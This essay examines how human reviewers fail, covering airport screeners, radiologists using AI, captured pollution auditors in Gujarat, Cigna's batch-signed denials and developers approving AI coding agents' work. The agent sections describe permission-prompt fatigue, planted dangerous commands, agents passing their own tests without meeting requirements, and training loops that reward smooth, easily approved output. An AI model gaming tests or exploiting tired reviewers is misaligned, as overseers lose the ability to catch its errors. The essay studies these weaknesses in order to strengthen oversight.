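Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag during screening. If the screener reports it, a message explains that the threat was fictitious. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under European rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

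At one European airport, screeners detected 88 percent of the fakes. Real weapons are too rare for a comparison. Fifty-one screeners also rated 600 of the fakes for realism. About a quarter had visible flaws, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. A similar share showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34 percent had at least one of these two problems. The rate was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags and suitcases.

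A screener can score well by learning to spot unrealistic fakes, without getting better at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. That seems fair for training, but an airport that uses the scores to decide who may work should probably count only fakes in bags and suitcases until the tray images look more realistic.

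Covert tests, in which undercover agents carry physical objects through the checkpoint, are a useful comparison. Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners at Los Angeles International failed to stop bomb materials in 75 percent of 70 tests. These tests differ from projected images in country, year and type of threat, and a screener can fail one without misreading an X-ray. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a high score on projected images means a secure checkpoint.

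Using hit rates to decide who must retrain also gives screeners a reason to stop more bags. Suppose a screener catches 88 percent of threats and stops 5 percent of harmless bags. By lowering the threshold until 12 percent of harmless bags are stopped, the same screener could catch 95 percent of threats with no change in d'. An airport may welcome the extra caution, but it should also record needless stops so that it doesn't mistake caution for skill. Under RADPEER, fear of consequences seems to make reviewers flag fewer errors, because they are scoring colleagues and can choose to be lenient.

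### When an AI reads the images too

The largest trial of AI in breast screening, Sweden's MASAI, randomised more than 105,000 women. According to Sánchez's summary, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. The workload fell by 44 percent, from two readings per woman to an average of about 1.1. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

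This is strong evidence that people and software together can do better than two people. It doesn't show that readers notice when the software is wrong, and in most cases there is no longer a second reader to catch the errors the first one misses.

Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for how suspicious each mammogram looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

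| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI's correct suggestions probably helped readers, so the difference between the columns overstates the harm from wrong ones. The AI was also fictitious, its error rate was far higher than that of real products, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But experience clearly gave readers only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

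Experience seemed to offer more protection against the AI's errors in a smaller study of brain scans than in mammography. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged scans that an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI's marks and only 7 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers in each group, the contrast with mammography could be due to chance.

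An AI that misses a cancer can also mislead readers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten National Health Service readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI. The study had only ten readers and an unusual number of AI errors, but the readers found many of the cancers when working without AI.

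Telling people about the danger may not be enough. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

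### Which checks would reveal deference

Ordinary peer review would probably miss most of this deference. A colleague who rereads a scan with the same AI marks on the screen may be misled in the same way and agree with the first reader. Hiding the marks from the second reader would make the readings more independent. Peer learning could help after a missed cancer is discovered, if the group sees what the software had marked at the time.

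A test set read without AI wouldn't reveal deference either. The NHS readers in the eye-tracking study would have done much better on such a test than they did with the software on. A more useful test would include real errors made by the software and have people read each case twice, some weeks apart, once with AI and once without. The difference between a person's two readings of the cases with errors would show how far that person follows the software. The test would probably understate the problem, because people who know it contains errors are likely to be more careful than usual.

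Planting test cases in live work avoids some of that artificial caution. A screening service could insert an old mammogram with a known cancer that the software had missed, and a healthy one that the software had wrongly marked. It would need both kinds, because a reader who distrusts every mark may still trust the software when it marks nothing. The software's real past errors would also be harder to recognise as planted than invented ones. The same approach could extend to planting errors in code written by AI agents.

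The numbers are manageable if the effect is large. With the formula used for colonoscopies, telling a detection rate of 71 percent from one of 39 percent takes

n = 7.84 × (0.206 + 0.238) / 0.32² ≈ 34

planted cancers with AI and another 34 without it. At one a week, that would take about 16 months per reader, compared with years for an audit of ordinary results. A smaller effect would take longer to detect, and the service would need to remove each planted case before it could reach a patient's record.

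Sánchez proposes that hospitals also monitor how often clinicians disagree with the AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated this as a safety measure. Like a run of unedited message drafts, a low rate of disagreement is ambiguous, and it can also mean that disagreeing is too burdensome. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, give the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless when an AI marks it as probably cancerous. To overrule the AI, the doctor must document the reasons, reassure the patient and accept the risk of being blamed later. A doctor who gives in may be doing so to avoid these burdens rather than because the AI was misleading, and a private test without those burdens would show which.

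## Auditors and insurance doctors paid by the party with an interest

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who inspected their pollution. Those auditors had a much larger incentive to stay quiet than a doctor who lets an AI's wrong label stand to avoid paperwork. Their work resembles that of AI reviewers, since both examine someone else's output and decide whether it meets a standard. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors, and measured the effect on the honesty of their reports and on the factories' pollution.

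### Auditors whom the plants chose

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

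Low audit prices suggest that many audit firms skipped the measurements. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000.

To check the auditors' readings, the researchers arranged back-checks, in which staff from engineering colleges repeated the measurements unannounced, at the same points in the plant and with the same methods. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors put 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7 percent above it. The back-checks put 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Auditors also reported fewer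 very low readings than the colleges found, probably because writing down a number just under the limit is cheaper than measuring a clean chimney.

Across all pollutants, auditors reported that nearly 85 percent of readings met the limit, while about 56 percent of back-check readings did. Readings can cluster just under a limit because plants spend only as much on filters as the law requires, or because the regulator set the limit at a level most plants already met, but then the back-checks would have clustered there too. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would take place, so some may have run their filters only for the auditor. That could explain part of the gap, but it would be a strange coincidence if so many plants cleaned up by just enough to pass.

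### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, continued under the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the others, so those plants could no longer dismiss a strict auditor, and audit firms could not win their business through a reputation for leniency.

These auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool raised for the study, whatever they reported. The fee covered the measurements and left a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

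In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

and averaged the scores across pollutants, giving water and air equal weight. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. This average preserves the sign of each difference, so random errors in both directions tend to cancel out, while steady under-reporting adds up. It therefore measures bias better than precision, which suits a system whose main problem is capture.

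| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, auditors' share minus back-checks' share | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particle readings just under the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between audit and back-check (standard deviations) | −0.30 | −0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent but did not disappear. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

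The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

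The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them remained over the limit. The dirtiest plants probably cut the most because honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power disconnected in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

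### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment can't show how much random assignment, separate payment or back-checks contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all three. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would probably be weak alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can still skip the measurements. Back-checks do little if the plant still picks the auditor, because auditors can still win clients by being lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs will still cut corners. This reasoning is persuasive, and it implies that an organisation that copies only the cheapest part can't expect the same result.

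Pay for accuracy started a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year. The timing fits an effect of the bonus, but the researchers did not randomise it, and something else could have changed that January. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. In the last season, firms that had recently had a plant back-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, but not at plants in the reformed one. They may have realised that a check could happen anywhere.

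Audit firms that worked under both systems evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was in their financial interest. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both at the same time. Over the two years, the same firms reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as compliant at plants in the reformed system. Better firms joining the reform can't explain this difference, and neither can extra income, which a firm could have spent on its work for either group. When the researchers compared each firm's reports with back-checks, the difference between the systems was less certain (p = 0.12) but in the same direction.

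Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal its weaknesses, because the colleges that did the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Insurance doctors who signed in batches

At the US health insurer Cigna, the doctors who review claims work for a company that saves money when they deny them. Cigna's software, PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's condition isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor approves the denial by signing it.

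In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor had signed 121,000 of them, about 40 hours of work at that speed. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

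A conventional denial, with screening by a nurse and review by a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often find it cheaper to pay a small claim. PxDx made denials cheap. The documents also showed that in 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

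Appeals are a weak check on such a system. Cigna expected about 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, but federal data cited by PBS News Hour suggest the actual rate was lower. Across insurers, customers appealed about 0.2 percent of more than 49 million denials in 2021. One patient who appealed, a physician, had been billed for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although they were unlikely to show one without a test. An outside doctor then reviewed the file and found the test justified. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests why a second opinion from the same employer may add little.

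Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that no patient goes without care because of the reviews, since they take place after treatment. In court, it has called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It said they could work quickly because they could rely on the coverage policies, which already reflected the medical evidence.

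That defence has some force, because a quick signature does little harm if the list is right. ProPublica's documents show how fast the doctors worked but not how many denials were wrong. An outside doctor could estimate this by reading a random sample of 400 files. At 15 minutes each, that would take 100 hours, the same as all 300,000 denials at an average of 1.2 seconds each. If 20 of the 400 denials proved wrong, the true share would probably lie between 3 and 8 percent, or roughly 9,000 to 24,000 patients in two months.

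### The lawsuit and the state rules

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed the main claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six named plaintiffs. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted Cigna's argument that those three lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The judge let the remaining plaintiffs continue with their claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and that it broke California's unfair competition law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

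Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, as the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) records. Two remain, and only one still has a claim under the California law. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek permission to represent everyone affected, with arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. The California ruling did not decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

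Many states already require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The California plaintiffs rely on a state rule that they say reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed physicians. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors would find this difficult if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from itself refusing care as medically unnecessary and requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make that decision. Several state legislatures have considered rules on AI in coverage decisions, according to the insurance broker NFP.

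Requiring a physician to decide does not settle what counts as a decision. Cigna maintains that its doctors reviewed and signed the denials. A rule that specified what the doctor must read, or required an outside check of a random sample, would be harder to satisfy with a signature alone.

### Why training would not help

A captured reviewer, unlike one who has lost skill, could find the fault but has a reason not to report it, or not to look. Some Gujarat auditors may never have known the true reading because they never took it, and a doctor who doesn't open a file doesn't know whether the denial is wrong. Reviewers can therefore be captured without hiding anything they know, if they could find the truth but doing so would be bad for their business.

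Training makes people better at finding faults but doesn't remove their reason for ignoring them. A course on sampling chimney gas would have taught the Gujarat firms to do what they already did for other clients in the same season. It might even have helped a dishonest firm invent more believable numbers. The child protection managers who ask about deadlines because inspectors check them are a milder case. Most of them already knew what good supervision looked like, so training would have taught them little.

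Bad incentives can also weaken skill over time. A doctor who has signed claims in batches for ten years has had little practice judging them from a full file, and might need training even if the employer removed the scorecard and asked for careful reviews. It would make sense to fix the incentives first and then test the doctor's skill, because a poor result under the old incentives could come from either problem.

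### Institutionalised distrust

Laux proposes that institutions design human oversight of AI on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. The proposal, called institutionalised distrust, comes from democratic theory. Elections, courts and the separation of powers guard against bad officials, which makes it more reasonable for citizens to trust the officials they have.

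Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision as the system makes it, from second-degree overseers, who correct decisions afterwards through audits, reviews or appeals. A doctor at Cigna would be a first-degree overseer and the outside doctor a second-degree one. Laux then gives six principles, intended mainly for public bodies. The table compares them with the closest features of the Gujarat system.

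| Laux's principle | Application to oversight of AI | Closest feature in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show evidence that overseers can do the job | Qualifications under the old system, measured accuracy under the reform |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate auditors | A three-year limit under the old system |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide | None, though back-checks added a second measurement |
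| Limited competence of institutions | Let separate bodies check one another | Colleges that never audited these plants themselves |
| Justiciability and accountability | Allow appeals, complaints and perhaps liability | Striking off under the old system, pay for accuracy under the reform |
| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how well | Auditors knew the odds of a back-check and how the bonus worked |

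Several of these features existed in Gujarat while auditors were filing false reports. The evidence from Gujarat counts most against rotation, which Laux recommends to stop auditors from pleasing developers in the hope of repeat business. A Gujarat audit firm had to leave a plant after three years, but the plant chose its successor, so every firm still had an incentive to be known as lenient, which random assignment removes.

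Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. Audit firms in Gujarat competed heavily, but they did so by offering cheap reports that passed. Competition presumably helps only if the customer wants the truth. The most obvious gap in the six principles is that none deals directly with who pays the overseer.

The back-checks fit Laux's scheme better, because Laux wants institutions to test empirically whether their overseers are effective, and a random back-check does that continuously. Laux admits that this is harder where people disagree about the right answer, as they often do about fairness. Unlike a chimney reading, a decision about whom to hire may have no true value to check against, so an organisation that wants to back-check such decisions first has to decide what counts as a mistake.

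Some American proposals for checking AI developers would recreate the old Gujarat arrangement. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that allows up to five such organisations. Under such frameworks, the developer would typically choose and pay the auditor. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that an insurer who underestimated a danger would lose its own money. This would give the insurer a good reason to look closely before an accident, but after one it would have the same reason as a health insurer to resist paying.

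### Outsiders who know the work less well

One objection to independent checkers is that they understand the work less well than the people they check. Laux accepts that rotating auditors can lower their competence, because each new auditor has to learn the system, and suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of skill.

Gujarat was an easy case in this respect. Auditors and colleges followed the same standard procedures, and the colleges were experienced, since they held the certificate for auditing the most polluting plants. Duflo and colleagues expect that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor must first learn a client's books, as in finance. Longer assignments need not make reviewers much less independent. A reviewer can stay with one AI system for several years, as long as the party with an interest neither selects the reviewer nor sets the fee.

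The back-checkers can also know less than the reviewers if experts have set the answers to planted cases beforehand, because anyone can then score a reviewer's verdict. Even where a checker has to judge the output afresh, independence may make up for some missing skill. In the worked example of d' and thresholds, the less skilled reviewer caught as many bad outputs as the more skilled reviewer did under pressure, but raised five times as many needless objections. Where needless objections are expensive, the organisation would do better to keep its experts and change how it pays them.

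### Reviewers who stop admitting mistakes

Distrust could also damage supervision, which depends on people admitting what they got wrong or found difficult. Some radiologists and social workers already feared being judged. If an admission can lower a reviewer's pay, the reviewer has a reason to keep quiet. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this objection, because it did not include supervision of the auditors and measured only what they reported.

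Random back-checks make it easier to protect reviewers who speak openly, because the checks find errors without anyone having to confess. An organisation could have one person draw the sample and use the results to decide who may continue as a reviewer. Reviewers could take doubtful cases to someone else, a supervisor with no say over pay, who would keep them confidential unless someone was still in danger. The organisation could also give full credit to a reviewer who reopens a case before the back-check reaches it. Since reviewers don't know which cases will be checked, this would reward them for correcting any mistake they notice.

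The penalties in Gujarat were mild. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy, yet auditors reported higher pollution at the reformed plants from the first season. In the second year, even the lowest fee was well above the average price under the old system. The ranking would work less well for colleagues than for rival firms, because a quarter of the colleagues would land in the lowest band however well everyone did, and each would have a reason not to help the others. A bonus for reaching a fixed standard would avoid both problems.

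## Software developers who approve the work of AI agents

A developer who uses an AI agent often wants quick approval as much as the Gujarat factories did, but is also the person who gives it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by reading a company's code, editing files and running programs. It may propose a plan first and ask permission to run certain commands as it works. At the end, it submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code, which the developer or a colleague can accept, amend or reject.

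*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. For the longest of these tasks, a reviewer receives the equivalent of more than three days' human work, which is as likely to have failed as to have succeeded.

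AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Writing a prompt might count as steering, so the figure is a poor guide to how many changes a person read closely.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

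According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate could be right. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they object when they have something substantial to read. They may also reject a sound plan because they have thought of a better one. Many users had largely stopped answering prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

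To measure reviewer fatigue, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

About 17 percent of testers refused the command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who saw the command late may also have been less careful from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

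The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less cautious than engineers on a live system, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also sells the product, so it had an interest in a good result for auto mode. It doesn't report how often the testers or the software refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate d' for either. These weaknesses matter, but only a very large bias could explain the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent.

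The testers would also have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of the ones it missed, which suggests that people and software tended to overlook the same dangers.

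In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when changes affect important production systems. Developers who see fewer and more serious prompts may well judge them better, since people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare.

### Twice as many changes per reviewer

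A developer can approve a command in a moment, but properly reviewing a finished pull request can take hours. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output with agents rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000.

The best evidence on how reviewers cope comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. After ten months, the company was close to its target and labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

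| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, which means the number without human review rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11).

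The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and to have approved the extra work without it. Some of those approvals may still have been careful, since a good change may need no comment. Reviewers also didn't approve AI-written work more readily than other work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to completion.

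The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts are a weak test for subtler problems. Before a faulty change is reverted, someone has to notice the fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. Reviewers who read less will notice fewer faults, and agents make patches easy to produce. The measure also misses code that works today but that nobody will be able to maintain in two years.

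The same company's figures on bug fixes are less reassuring. At the levels of AI use reached in April 2026, developers produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, or new ones that the agents had introduced. He and colleagues had no data to distinguish the two.

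### Shortcuts in reading an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they review code from agents. Some were strict, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would later ask exactly how the code worked. But most relied on shortcuts, and the researchers describe four.

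Developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd. When the work involved a language or library they didn't know, they trusted the agent. One developer, who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

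All four can be sensible. Nobody can read everything, and a good set of tests may catch faults that a tired reader would miss. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could ignore the code. But agents often write the tests too. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that when a coding agent can run its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't show that it built what the user asked for. As with the readings just under the legal limit in Gujarat, the work passes the check but may meet few other requirements.

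Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks and looked at the result. That was reasonable when they were interviewed, in July and August 2025, but it gives less protection when an agent runs for hours. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the sample can't show how common each shortcut is.

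*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed a larger group, 203 developers, about how they check code from agents. Fifty-six percent said they inspect the line-by-line changes, and 38 percent said they rely on automated tests. Only 2 percent said they generally found the review unchallenging. The developers were describing their own habits, and those who skim may sincerely count that as inspection.

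### Learning with an assistant

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had mostly learned to program before agents existed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people learn something new with AI help. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

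The group with AI scored 50 percent on average, and the group without it scored 67 percent (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and learned by fixing them. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

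How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
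| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The first and last patterns began in almost the same way, which gives some hope that people can delegate code and still understand it. But the groups are very small, and the participants chose their own approach. Curious people probably ask more questions and would also learn more without AI.

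The trial measured a single session of learning, so it can't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. A 2018 study of accountants, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, provides more direct evidence. The accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when it was taken away they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, and they expect that people would learn even less with an agent, which demands less thought from its user. An experiment by Balepur and colleagues, summarised in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, supports this. People with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less, and they lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the code without the agent.

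### How oversight may wear down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these concerns into the argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of automated industrial systems lose practice, yet still have to take over in the rare cases the system can't handle, which tend to be the hardest.

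Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because the overseer is also the user. The same person has to pursue their own goal, follow a long stream of actions and judge whether each one is safe. Few of the approvals matter, so people fall back on quick, habitual judgments and find it hard to switch to careful thought when a dangerous request appears. Over months, they also lose the knowledge they need to evaluate requests carefully.

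The results from Anthropic's planted commands and the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fit the claim that attention falls under a heavy load of approvals. The evidence that reviewing agents' work causes a lasting loss of skill is less direct, because it comes from studies of other activities. These include the Polish colonoscopy study and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. No study has tested the same developers before and after a year of reviewing agents.

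### When tired approvals become training data

The most original part of the paper is about how developers use the approvals afterwards. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users accept their work. Suppose a tired reviewer approves any plan that reads smoothly. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour smooth plans, confident summaries and fewer interruptions. This makes the work easier to approve without thinking, so reviewers scrutinise the next version even less, and their approvals become an even worse training signal.

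Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how little an approval can tell a developer. Assume that people approve 97 percent of harmless commands, as they do prompts in general, and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, as the testers did. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command was harmless by

0.97 / 0.864 = 1.12

After 50 or more prompts, when testers approved about 95 percent of dangerous commands, the factor would be only 1.02. An approval is then almost no evidence that a command is safe, though it may still reflect how pleasant the request was to read. Refusals would be more informative, because people would refuse dangerous commands about 4.5 times as often as harmless ones, but they are rare.

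This outcome can arise unintentionally whenever the agent's developer measures approval but wants correct work that someone has checked. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't show that it has occurred in any coding agent, but they cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them, which makes the first step plausible. The loop's strength depends on how much weight a company gives to approvals compared with tests and other signals, which companies rarely disclose. A company could weaken the loop by having independent experts recheck a sample of approved work before using the approvals in training.

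### Remedies and how far they have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen measures. Some belong in the software, such as asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Others are up to the organisation that employs the reviewers. The researchers draw on earlier work and add some ideas of their own, but they don't test the measures.

| Remedy | What the organisation does | Closest evidence |
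|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Has reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI | No trial; doctors who worked both with and without AI kept their detection rate in Japan but not in Poland |
| Rotation | Moves people between tasks, or between work with and without AI | No trial with code reviewers |
| Role separation | Chooses reviewers who gain nothing from an approval | The Gujarat experiment, which combined it with other changes |
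| Monitoring of review time | Looks for reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant | Nobody has validated it as a sign of worse judgment |
| Planted errors | Inserts known faults and counts how many reviewers catch | Used as a measure in airports, breast screening and Anthropic's study; less certain as training |

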